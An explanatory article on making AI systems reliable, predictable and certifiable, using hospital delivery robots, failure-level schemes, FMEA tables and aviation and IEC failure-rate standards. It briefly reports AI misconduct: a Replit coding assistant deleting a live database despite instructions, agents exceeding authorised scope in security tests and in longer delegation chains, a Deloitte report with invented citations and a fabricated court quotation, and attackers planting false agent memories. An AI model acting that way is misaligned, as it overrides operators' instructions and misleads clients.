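# Making AI systems reliable and predictable enough to trust, and certifying them for a specific purpose

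## What reliability, predictability and trust mean for an AI system

AI reliability is the branch of engineering concerned with whether an AI system does its intended job dependably. These systems include models that label medical images, robots that carry goods through buildings, and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. Most of the methods come from older industries, where makers of aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars have to show how often a product fails, how badly and in what circumstances. That work often ends in certification, a formal finding by an authorised or independent body that the product meets stated requirements.

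How to reach such a finding for AI systems is much less settled, and specialists do not even agree on the vocabulary. This is a practical problem for anyone who has to show or judge that a particular robot or AI system is fit for a specific purpose, because evidence that a system is accurate may not show that it is reliable, and a fairly reliable system can still fail at moments nobody foresees.

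### Reliability and accuracy

Reliability is how dependably a system will perform its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. This definition closely follows the international standard that NIST, the US standards agency, uses in its guidance on AI risk. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), a glossary of terms that an international expert panel raised, instead defines reliability as a capacity that the system has already demonstrated on the same task. The two definitions agree only if the future resembles the past, which is an assumption that needs to be defended.

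*Reliability & Trustworthiness*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, uses a more demanding definition, under which a reliable system continues to meet well-defined requirements even in new or changing environments. This is a reasonable goal but poorly suited to certification, because nobody can collect evidence about conditions that nobody has described. It is more useful to define reliability under stated conditions and to treat robustness separately, as how well performance holds when inputs or surroundings change slightly or a tool fails.

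Accuracy is simpler. It is the share of cases that a system gets right, and it leaves out a lot. Suppose a hospital tries three robots that carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, for a thousand trips each. The first robot fails on 100 trips, all of which needed a lift that was out of order. The second also fails on 100, but nobody can find anything those trips have in common. The third fails on two, without pattern or warning.

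The first two robots have the same accuracy and, over those thousand trips, the same reliability. But the hospital could start using the first one right away, with porters taking the trips that need the broken lift and the robot taking the other 900, on which it has not failed so far. With the second robot, staff must either check every delivery or accept that one in ten will go missing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an accuracy score cannot distinguish an AI agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

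They also hold that a system which fails in expected ways is preferable to one which fails rarely but unpredictably. This goes too far as a general ranking, because the better choice depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone notices it in time. If the robots carry lunch, two unexplained failures in a thousand are a nuisance, and the hospital should buy the third robot. If they carry a drug that a patient cannot miss, the first robot may well be the safer purchase, with a porter handling the trips it is known to fail, especially as staff who have watched several hundred successful deliveries tend to stop checking.

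Capability does not guarantee reliability, and a system with modest abilities can be very reliable within the narrow range of work that suits it. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy.

### The reliability triangle

If the maker of the third robot advertised it as "99.8% reliable", a buyer would learn almost nothing from the figure. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence.

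Without a definition of failure, the maker can count a delivery as a success even if it arrived two hours late, or arrived on time because the robot pushed through a closed isolation ward. Pan and colleagues therefore want the definition to cover unacceptable ways of working as well as wrong results: unauthorised actions, breaches of privacy or policy, and unsafe use of tools. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In a simple count of failed tasks, that deletion would carry the same weight as a formatting error.

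For systems that reason in text, Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning as a failure of reasoning. They consider a system to have behaved reliably if it detects a gap in its own reasoning and passes the case to a person. By that rule, a robot that called a porter for every trip would never fail, so anyone who counts hand-overs as successes should also report how often they happen.

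The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, places and conditions that the claim covers. If the maker ran all thousand trips at night in empty corridors, the 99.8% applies only to those conditions. For an AI agent, the envelope also includes the tools it can call, the gradual changes its operators expect in its surroundings, and any attempts to mislead it.

Evidence, the remaining corner, comes from tests before deployment and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. Pan and colleagues tie it to the exact configuration in use, including the versions of the model, prompts, tools, software and hardware. When any of these changes, the operator has to record the change and retest whatever it affects. This is a heavy demand when the supplier updates the model several times a year, but a weaker one seems inadequate, because results measured on one version may not hold for the next.

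### Predictable to whom, from what, and how far ahead

Predictability is how well someone can tell in advance what a system will do, especially when it will fail. Doyle and colleagues distinguish it from reliability because a failure can be predictable, as the first robot shows. According to the AI-governance vendor Holistic AI, the international standard on AI terminology describes predictability as a property that lets people make reliable assumptions about a system's output.

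*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposes predicting whether an AI system's result will be valid, meaning correct, safe or otherwise good enough. The output itself is probably the wrong thing to predict, because people often use AI to produce what they cannot produce themselves, and a writing assistant would be useless if its user could foresee every sentence. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars, each of which performs acceptably 62.5% of the time. Whether the first car will cope depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and whether the second will cope depends almost entirely on fog. The next two are predictable to someone who knows both the road and the weather. For the last two, neither fact helps much, at least in any simple combination.

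Those cars show why nobody can call a system predictable without saying who is predicting and with what information. Zhou and colleagues build this into their definition. They take a family F of predictors that someone could construct within a given budget of data, time and computing power. They compare each predictor's forecasts with what then happens, and the average penalty of the best one is the system's unpredictability, Q:

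Q = the minimum, over all predictors p in F, of the average of S(p, v)

Here v is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and S is a penalty for being wrong. A common choice for S is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome.

For the second hospital robot, the best forecast is a 90% chance of success on every trip, which gives an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. For the first robot, a forecaster who knows which trips need the broken lift is always right and has a penalty of zero. A forecaster who does not know about the lift has an average penalty of 0.09 for the first robot too, so to that person the two robots are equally unpredictable. Whether the first robot is more predictable therefore depends on whether the hospital collects the information about the lift.

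The third robot exposes a weakness in the measure. A forecast of 99.8% on every trip receives a penalty of only about 0.002, which makes this robot look far more predictable than the second, although nobody foresees either of its failures. Zhou and colleagues see a related problem with a system that always fails, which has an unpredictability of zero, so they want predictability and good performance together. Someone who cares about the two lost deliveries also needs to know whether the forecasts were lower on the trips that failed. Engineers call this discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate successes from failures.

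A program that gives the same result each time it runs may still be unpredictable in practice. An imaginary forecaster with unlimited resources could predict a fully deterministic system perfectly, but the pattern may be far too complex for a real forecaster to find.

How far ahead a forecast looks also matters. Forecasting how many hours an AI assistant will save a software firm over six months requires different data from forecasting whether a chatbot will answer the next question correctly, and it leaves much more room for error. The forecaster may be a person, the system itself reporting its confidence, or a separate model trained on past test results. Some forecasters wait until they have seen the output and then decide whether to use it. This is easier than forecasting beforehand, but it suits a draft letter better than a vehicle already in motion.

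An unreliable system can still be useful where its performance can be forecast well. Zhou and colleagues describe a "validity envelope", the set of cases in which expected performance stays above one threshold and the forecaster's error stays below another. The operator runs the system only on those cases.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people hold towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists agree on this distinction, and that both trust and trustworthiness depend on the task. For example, it may be sensible to trust an assistant to rename files but not to delete them. Holistic AI cites the terminology standard's definition of trustworthiness as the ability to meet people's expectations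 "in a verifiable way". Reliability is only part of trustworthiness. SCAI gives the example of a self-driving car that people might judge untrustworthy because it drives unlike a human.

People can trust a system more than it deserves and misuse it, or trust it too little and leave a useful tool unused. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates perceived trust, which rests on users' beliefs, from demonstrated trust, which rests on how the system performs in specific situations. Baltes and colleagues criticise studies of coding assistants for treating trust as the rate at which developers accept suggestions. A developer under a deadline may accept code without trusting it. Several of the studies they criticise have co-authors from companies that sell such tools.

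In a distinction drawn from philosophy, trust is well grounded when it matches what the system can do, and justified when it rests on good evidence. A buyer who relies on convincing but forged test reports has justified trust that is not well grounded, while one who happens to guess the right level of trust has well-grounded trust that is not justified. A certificate should spare its reader both situations, so the evidence behind it must be sound and open to checking.

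### Verification, validation and certification

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its intended purpose. A hospital robot specified to deliver to the nurses' station can pass verification and still fail validation, because nobody is at the station at night. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" to mean testing a model on data they held back during training. That test is worth doing, but it cannot show by itself that a system suits a particular ward.

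Testing also differs from verification. Doyle and colleagues describe testing as running a system in several conditions and watching for defects, whereas verification must produce a convincing argument that the system will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances. Much of modern AI lacks the specification needed to begin such an argument. Zhou and colleagues observe that general-purpose models have no single task to specify, and consider full verification infeasible for many of them. Even a narrow task can be hard to specify. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, point out that a good driver sometimes breaks a rule, for instance by briefly crossing to the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash.

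Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations that apply to it, and they call it a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. A certificate is therefore only as informative as the requirements behind it. They found that most standards of the time offered little guidance on autonomy or uncertainty, so a system could comply with them while the hardest questions about it remained unanswered.

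### What practitioners mean by a trustworthy system

People who build and buy these systems describe trustworthiness in plainer words. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eighteen senior practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, cars, banking and government. They agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does it consistently, and does nothing else. A defence architect wanted the same question to produce the same result, and a small change in the input to produce a small change in the output. He also wanted to be sure the system was not contacting "some secret server somewhere".

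Generative AI fits this description badly. A development lead in aviation planning described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but nobody knows which ones are wrong. Such a system fails as unpredictably as the second robot, and twice as often.

The interviewees differed over what to do about it. Some measure outcomes in use and make corrections; others rely on staged tests and quality gates, as they would for any risky component. The defence architect prefers to define success as a range and watch for drift outside it. A fourth approach treats the model as untrusted and puts safeguards in the architecture around it; one government team, for example, never gives the model citizens' raw personal data. Many organisations mix these approaches. An engineer of underwater vehicles described how his colleagues extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled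 tests. In the triangle's terms, they changed the configuration but relied on evidence from the old one. The $5 million machine veered off course after its third obstacle until a fail-safe stopped it.

Eighteen people, recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, cannot represent whole industries, and Bosch and colleagues do not claim that they do. Their agreement still has some value because their jobs have very different tolerances for error. In the strictest of these jobs, an architect of driver-assistance systems works towards a target of one failure in a hundred million hours. He said that his field does not yet have the tools or methods to make an assurance case, the structured argument that such a system is acceptable.

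### Do we not trust people without predicting them?

These requirements may seem stricter than what we ask of people. A patient can trust a surgeon without being able to predict how the scalpel will move. The standard definition in psychology, which Baltes and colleagues quote from Mayer and co-authors, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control them. Some philosophers think that monitoring rules out trust. On their view, we rely on a thoroughly tested and supervised robot but do not trust it.

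The patient still relies on prediction, however, and other people have done much of it on the patient's behalf. A licence is a forecast that its holder will handle the ordinary cases in a stated practice, an idea Fisher and colleagues trace to the craft guilds of twelfth-century Europe. A track record adds evidence about this particular surgeon. Liability gives the surgeon and the hospital a reason to take care, and gives the patient some recourse if they do not.

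Each of these supports is weaker for an AI system. An examination tells us a lot about a human candidate because we have long experience of how people who pass it behave, and we have no comparable experience of a new model. A track record is less informative because a software update can replace the system that earned it, whereas a surgeon with a good record is still the same surgeon next year. Liability cannot deter a model, so it has to deter the companies that build and run it, and it also depends on predictability. As Zhou and colleagues explain, liability for harm from AI applies where a different decision could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk, and the test is whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm. If none could, an injured person may struggle to hold anyone responsible.

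The objection works only against the demand that we foresee everything a system will do before we depend on it, which nobody needs from a surgeon or a robot. We can still require that someone competent has worked out where the system can be expected to succeed, and that someone is held responsible if that judgement was careless. If philosophers prefer to call the result justified reliance rather than trust, the practical work changes little.

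The person doing that work must make a claim about one configuration of one system and support it with evidence that an independent reader can check. The claim must include the system's purpose, the conditions in which it is meant to operate, what counts as failure and how much failure is tolerable. The person must also give a usable forecast of where the system will fail, and state which changes to the system or its surroundings would invalidate the claim.

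## Finding the levels at which an AI system can fail

Engineers divide a system into levels and look for possible failures at each one, because an examiner who treats the system as a single object will see that it failed but not why. When a hospital robot delivers a medicine late, for example, the cause may be a faulty chip, a misread door sign, repeated calls to a broken lift, or a manager who sent the standby porter home.

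The word "level" has two meanings in this work. A level of operation is a part or layer of the working system where failures can arise, such as the model or the organisation that runs it. An engineer can repair one level of operation without changing the others. A level of description is a way of describing the same system, by its goal, its procedure or its physical workings. Changing the level of description does not repair the system, but it can let the engineer predict failures that another description would hide.

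### Four levels of operation

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels, which they call technical components, operational loops, agentic conduct, and network and governance.

Component failures arise in the model, its data, the search tools that fetch its documents, or the servers that run it. For example, Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal decided the resulting case in 2024. A suitable control is to check each answer against the airline's current fare rules before the customer sees it.

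The operational loop is the cycle in which an agent observes, plans, acts and checks the result. It can go wrong even when each output looks sensible. A robot delivering medicine may keep calling a lift that is out of order until the delivery is an hour late. Having the robot call a porter after a set number of retries would limit the delay. Memory is also part of the loop, because an agent that keeps notes between tasks may act on an outdated note or a false one planted by an attacker.

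Conduct concerns whether the agent's actions stay within its authority. The robot that arrives on time by crossing a closed isolation ward fails at this level, even if its loop worked perfectly. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its access like that of untrusted software. Training can make an agent more likely to follow the rules, but they want a separate mechanism to enforce those rules, such as a door lock that opens only for wards on the delivery order. In 2026 several organisations reported that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope during security tests.

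Network and governance failures arise between agents, or between agents and the people responsible for them. If one agent summarises a prescription for a second, which summarises it for a third, the third may never receive the instruction to keep the medicine cold. Passing along the original prescription with the summary would prevent this. Failures also depend on how the agents are arranged. Everything that relies on a single coordinator can fail when it does, and agents that all consult one another can settle on the same mistake.

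Some failures arise from how the parts of a system interact. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an old procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. Each may look fine when tested alone, so the examiner also has to test the connections between them.

### The hardware underneath

All four levels depend on the computer calculating correctly, which it usually does. A crash is easy to notice. Silent data corruption is harder to notice because a hardware fault produces an incorrect result without any error signal, and the software continues using it.

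Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices in its AI hardware. Engineers had previously reduced random bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, to about one per million. Meta attributes the increase to denser chips. It gives no time period, so the figure can't be converted into failures per hour, and the figure comes from data centres rather than robots.

Training a large model uses thousands of chips at once, so such faults happen regularly. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its models of that name, describes a system that immediately repeats any training step with suspicious measurements. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or roughly one confirmed case in every 6,700 steps. The true rate may be higher, because corruption that left the measurements looking normal would not have triggered a repeat.

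Experiments suggest this gap is serious. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits while training two small language models. They compared the largest jump in training error with the difference that remained at the end. Some faults caused a large jump that later training mostly repaired. Others, in the calculations that determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier word, barely disturbed the training error at first but left the greatest lasting damage. A team that watches only for sudden jumps could miss the worst faults. Xia and colleagues propose doing those calculations twice and comparing the results, with lighter monitoring elsewhere. Their full method added 1.65% to 6.76% to running time. The models had at most about a billion parameters, so the added running time and the benefit for much larger models remain uncertain.

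Hardware can also corrupt a finished model while people are using it. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, a 2026 paper on hardware faults, explains that a model generates text piece by piece, so an error at one step can influence everything after it. A user who sees the resulting wrong answer will probably blame the model. An investigator who cannot reproduce the answer on another machine has a reason to examine the chip, though answers can also differ between runs without a hardware fault.

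Testing a device once before delivery is not enough. Meta has seen devices begin to miscalculate only after months of use, and some faults appear only with certain data or at certain temperatures. Meta runs one set of tests across all its machines every 45 to 60 days and shorter tests alongside normal work. A hospital cannot copy that whole programme for a single robot, but it can ask the supplier how often the hardware checks itself and what happens when a check fails.

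### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers by the kind of decision each makes, and use flying as their example. The reactions layer makes quick adjustments to the surroundings, as an autopilot does. The rules layer applies written rules, such as the rules of the air, to normal situations. The principles layer deals with situations that the rules do not cover or where following them would do harm, using the kind of judgement that pilots call airmanship.

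Suppose a drone is about to crash, and a nearby unpopulated area lies beyond its geofence, an electronic boundary it is not allowed to cross. Fisher and colleagues argue that the drone's operator should warn air traffic control and cross the boundary rather than stay inside it and crash where people live. Software that replaces the operator needs some way to make the same choice.

Simpler machines may need no principles layer. A robot vacuum cleaner that is stuck or overheating can switch itself off, and the worst likely result is that someone trips over it. The same rule would be disastrous for a drone in the air. Fisher and colleagues expected automated trading systems to operate without a principles layer because trading happens too fast, even though these systems can disrupt a whole market.

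The three layers help an examiner find failures caused by obedience. If the drone obeys its geofence and hits a crowd, an examiner using the four-level scheme would record a breach of safety under conduct, but might not find the cause, which is that the drone could not recognise an exception. The four levels are better for finding outdated memories, instructions lost between agents, and managers who ignore alarms. Fisher and colleagues think their layers could extend to groups of machines, but none of the layers covers the human organisation around the machines.

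The two schemes can also conflict. A strict external control would stop the drone from entering the forbidden area, and so prevent the decision that the principles layer exists to make. A person can authorise the exception if there is time. Otherwise, the designers have to write it into the control beforehand, with narrow conditions, and accept that they will not foresee every emergency. I would not let a drone override its boundary whenever its reasoning favoured doing so, because a faulty principles layer could then defeat every rule beneath it.

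Examiners also need to know why a system broke a rule. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds deliberately because this seems the only way to avoid a crash. Examiners cannot distinguish the two cases by speed alone, yet the first calls for better data and the second for a review of the car's priorities.

### Describing the goal, the procedure and the workings

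In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any information-processing system. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the steps and internal representations the system uses to approach that solution. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. In Marr's example, a cash register does arithmetic at the computational level, so the order of a customer's items should not change the total. A person can predict this without knowing how the register adds or whether it contains gears or a chip.

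*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI. A language model's basic training goal is to predict the next piece of text. Researchers predicted from this goal alone that models would do better when the correct answer was a common piece of text, even in tasks where that should make no difference. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. Later models may count much better, but the example shows that researchers can foresee a weakness without looking inside the model.

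At the algorithmic level, researchers infer a model's procedure from the pattern of its mistakes. Models that process both images and text sometimes mix up the features of several objects, such as reporting a red circle when the picture contains a red square and a blue circle. Ku and colleagues explain this as interference between objects that the model processes at the same time. If that is right, a pharmacy robot that uses such a model to pick medicines should make more mistakes when the packets on a shelf look similar. The pharmacy can test this before putting the robot into use.

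For language models, the implementation level usually means the artificial neurons and the strengths of their connections. Researchers can replace the values at one point in the network with values from another run and see whether the answer changes. This lets them predict what will happen if they alter or disable that part. Finding a pattern that accompanies a behaviour is weaker evidence, because the pattern may play no role in producing it.

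A prediction at one level can fail because the levels below it do not behave as expected. Ku and colleagues tested how language models choose between gambles. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they almost always chose the gamble with the best average payout. Without that step, they chose erratically and sometimes ignored the probabilities. A forecast based only on the goal would have been good when the models wrote out their reasoning but poor when they did not.

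An accurate account of a model's neurons will not predict its output if the chip running it miscalculates. Studying one part of a network may also mislead, since several parts may produce a behaviour together. In a neural network, the procedure and the mechanism are hard to separate, so the boundary between these levels is not always clear. An examiner should therefore use descriptions of the levels to decide what to test, then run the tests on the exact configuration that will go into service.

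### One incident at every level

In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. Deloitte's report contained apparent AI-generated errors, including references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court.

Pan and colleagues classify this mainly as a component failure, because a model seems to have produced claims without sources. This classification explains where the errors began but not how they reached the client. At the loop level, no effective check compared each reference with a real document before the text went into the report. At the conduct level, presenting an invented quotation as a court's words was dishonest, although a drafting tool has little authority to exceed. At the governance level, the firm's review did not stop the errors. A faulty chip is possible in principle but is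 an unlikely explanation for several well-formed references.

Marr's levels are more useful in this case than the layers of Fisher and colleagues, which add little because citing real sources is an ordinary rule and the situation called for no exception. At the computational level, someone who knew only the training goal could have predicted that the model might produce a likely-looking reference whether or not the work existed. The algorithmic level concerns whether the tool looked up its sources or generated them from memory. At the implementation level, researchers might find the parts of the network involved, which could help the model's developer but would be of little use to a consultancy.

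A better model would probably invent fewer references. But a firm that buys its model from someone else has much more control over its own review than over the model, and requiring someone to open every cited source would work with any model.

### Building a failure table

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, applies this kind of thinking before an incident. The team lists the system's parts and the connections between them, level by level. For each part and connection, they record how it could fail, the likely cause, the effect, the sign that would reveal the failure and the control that would prevent or limit it.

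Pan and colleagues provide a general version for AI systems, with causes, warning signs and controls for a dozen types of failure. Their summary has no column for effects, which depend on how people use the system. The examiner has to add that column. For a robot that carries medicines, three rows might look like this:

| Failure and level | Cause | Effect | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
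| Robot misreads ward signs (component) | Hospital installed new signs after the robot's tests | Medicine goes to the wrong ward | More errors on a fixed set of trial deliveries | Porters serve the changed wards until the robot passes new tests |
| Robot enters a closed ward (conduct) | Its access pass opens every door | Infection may spread | Door request that does not match the delivery order | Lock admits the robot only to wards on the order |
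| Robot leaves a medicine in a warm room (network) | One agent dropped "keep cold" from its summary for another | Patient receives a spoiled dose | Summary differs from the prescription | Agents pass on the original prescription, and the pharmacy checks storage instructions |

A failure at one level often causes a failure at another. Misreading a sign is a component failure that could lead the robot into the closed ward. The team should follow each effect until it reaches a patient, a member of staff or a point where a control reliably stops it. The effect column then shows which rows deserve the most attention. Pan and colleagues suggest estimating risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. That is a reasonable start, but an average can hide a rare catastrophe, so the team should also record the worst plausible effect in the table.

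FMEA can cover only failures that somebody thinks of. Porters and nurses on the team will probably think of some that engineers would miss, and reports of incidents elsewhere will add others. FMEA also treats failures one at a time, so it does not show how often several occur together.

### When parts fail together

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes failure in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that they all succeed is:

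0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The whole task therefore succeeds only 37% of the time. To raise this to 99%, each step would have to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

But the steps may not be independent. If all 100 depend on a network connection that is down for one run in every hundred, and nothing else goes wrong, the whole task succeeds 99% of the time. At the other extreme, each step might fail on a different run, so that every run contains one failure and none succeeds. Each step succeeds 99% of the time in both cases, so knowing that rate only narrows the task's success rate to between 0% and 99%. The task's success rate is even harder to calculate if the agent notices and corrects its own mistakes. It is safer to measure complete tasks as well as individual steps.

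Shared causes of failure can help a long chain of steps, but they weaken a pair of checks. Suppose two programs check prescriptions and each misses one error in 100. If they are independent, both will miss the same error once in 10,000. If they always miss the same errors, the second check adds nothing and one error in 100 still gets through. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

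If checker B misses half of the errors that checker A misses, one error in 200 gets past both (0.01 × 0.5). That is 50 times the rate for independent checkers, even though each checker scores the same when tested alone.

There is good reason to doubt that AI agents fail independently. Pan and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which agents that used the same model strongly tended to fail together. They conclude that engineers should not multiply the reliabilities of separate agents without evidence that their failures are independent. The tendency probably varies in strength with the model and the task, so a result from one pair of agents does not establish how strong it is in another.

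In the same experiments, agents in some systems with a central coordinator exceeded their authority more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even while they completed more tasks. A developer who measured only completed tasks would have seen an improvement and missed the violations.

Failures can also spread between different kinds of components. Fenglian Pan and colleagues injected errors into the modules that a simulated self-driving car uses to detect objects and estimate its own position. They found that a statistical model in which an error in one module could trigger errors in another described the results better than models that treated the modules as independent. A simulator lets researchers know exactly which error came first, but it cannot show how often cars would fail on real roads.

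A second agent is therefore most useful when it brings new evidence. Two copies of a language model that read the same blurred label may well make the same mistake. A scanner that reads the packet's barcode has a better chance of catching the mistake, unless the pharmacy has put the wrong barcode on the packet. To measure the benefit, the hospital can plant known errors among the test packets and, of those the language model misses, count how many the scanner catches.

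## Stating the purpose, the operating envelope and the tolerable failure rate

A failure table shows what could go wrong with a system, but not how often its owner can accept each failure. For that, the examiner needs a written claim precise enough for a test to disprove.

A hypothetical hospital uses twenty robots to carry medicines between wards, for a total of 60,000 operating hours a year. The hospital will accept at most one collision causing injury per 100,000 hours. Nobody could test this limit yet, because it leaves open whether a bruise is an injury, whether hours on the charger count, and whether the robots may enter the children's ward.

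### What goes into a claim

A claim starts with the intended function, preferably stated as a result that someone can observe. A tester can check "carrying a sealed box to the ward named on the order and releasing it to a member of staff", whereas "supporting medicine logistics" is too vague to test. The claim then identifies the users and anyone else the system might affect, including visitors with walking frames, because the hospital can train its nurses to work with the robots but can't train every visitor.

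The operating envelope then sets the places and conditions in which the system is meant to work. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on airliner systems, takes the envelope from the aircraft's flight manual, plus any changes that its emergency procedures make. Manufacturers must consider weather such as turbulence and lightning, and conditions inside the aircraft such as vibration, leaking fluids and uneven electrical power. Conditions in service should be no harsher than those for which the equipment has qualified. By the same rule, a trial of the robots on dry floors does not cover a freshly mopped corridor.

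The claim must also specify the configuration. For the robots, this should include the hardware and software versions and the map, since a new map can send them down a corridor where nobody has tested them.

Next, the claim has to define failure, sort failures by severity, and set a tolerable rate for each class in a unit that suits the harm, such as collisions per hour or medicine mix-ups per delivery. The definition of an hour affects how many failures the target allows. If the hospital counted every hour of the year, including time on the charger, its twenty robots would accumulate 175,200 hours, and the same target would allow 1.75 injuring collisions a year instead of 0.6.

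Finally, the claim states what the system must do outside its envelope. Stopping and calling a porter may be enough in an empty corridor, but a robot that stops in front of a fire door creates a new danger.

### Starting from a human licence

People already do many of the jobs that engineers want to automate, and often need a licence for them. Fisher and colleagues propose a four-step method that uses that licence to find the requirements for the software.

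The first is to find an equivalent software test for each thing the licence tests. A simulator can test physical skill, such as the fine adjustments needed to land an aircraft, with separate tests of the component skills. Testing knowledge of the job and its rules needs more care. A written exam works for people because their memories are limited, so they have to reason about the subject to answer the questions. Software could memorise all the answers and still be unable to apply them. The examiner should instead build scenarios in which the system behaves properly only if it uses the knowledge, or prove mathematically that certain properties always hold.

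Licensing may also cover judgement about which rules matter most. If the software represents its priorities explicitly, the examiner can verify them directly. Otherwise the examiner has to test the software in scenarios where those priorities conflict.

The second step is to list what licensing examiners assume about people without testing it. They don't check that a pilot knows passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. A pilot may also recognise a sound as bad without having heard it before, and is unlikely to crash on purpose because of a strong wish to stay alive. Software has none of this unless someone provides it. However, some requirements for human pilots can be dropped. Fisher and colleagues see no need to check software for aggression or a big ego.

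The examiner next lists the legal rules that apply, including any the licence leaves out, and asks which are absolute, which matter more than others, and when the system may break one. It also helps to rank bad outcomes. A drone that has to crash should hit a pile of rubbish rather than the parked car beside it, and property rather than a person. The answers depend on the country. When Fisher and colleagues wrote, German law did not let a driver exceed the speed limit even to save a life, so an exception that seems obvious to an engineer may be illegal.

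The last step is to examine the interface, the controls and displays that the person uses now. These may rely on the user having human hands, human reaction times or ordinary common sense. Aircraft don't have a sensor for every obvious fault, because a pilot would notice if a wing came off. In one case, an engine exploded and set off many apparently unrelated alerts, but the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. Designers can keep the existing interface, add another for the software, or replace it, but in each case they have to find out what the person was contributing.

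Context can shorten the resulting list. An autopilot that works only at cruising altitude does not need to meet the requirements for landing, although every human pilot does.

A hospital porter may not need a licence, but the method still works with the hospital's training checklist. The checklist might cover routes, hygiene rules and how to handle cold medicines. It probably omits giving way to a resuscitation team, because any porter would do that without being told. The method is weaker on failures that people don't have, such as a robot hitting a glass door because sunlight has blinded its laser sensor, so the hospital needs its failure table as well.

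### Where tolerable rates come from

Aviation has the best-known set of rates. FAA sorts failure conditions by their worst effects and allows less frequent failures as the effects get worse:

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or physical distress that may include injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
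| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the crew | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

For the last row, the rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*, which contains the European rules for large aeroplanes, has the same requirement. EASA sets the probability at "less than" one in a billion, while the FAA writes "on the order of" one in a billion and may accept a calculated figure up to three times higher.

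The one-in-a-billion figure is calculated from past accident records. According to *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance on the same rule, there was roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. New aircraft should do no worse, so the limit for all systems together is one serious accident per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of that limit, or one per billion hours.

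10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

So the figure applies to a single failure condition, not a whole aircraft, and it depends on a round guess that an aircraft has 100 such conditions. The FAA still uses values from the Concorde programme because the safety record has remained acceptable, but it does not treat them as goals for accident rates. A manufacturer cannot rely on the calculation alone if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

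Factories and machines more often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It assigns a safety integrity level, or SIL, to each safety function, such as an emergency brake. The figures depend on how often the function has to act:

| Level | Needed once a year or less: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
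| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Fisher and colleagues count five levels because they include a level 0 for functions with no safety requirement, but the standard's table has four.

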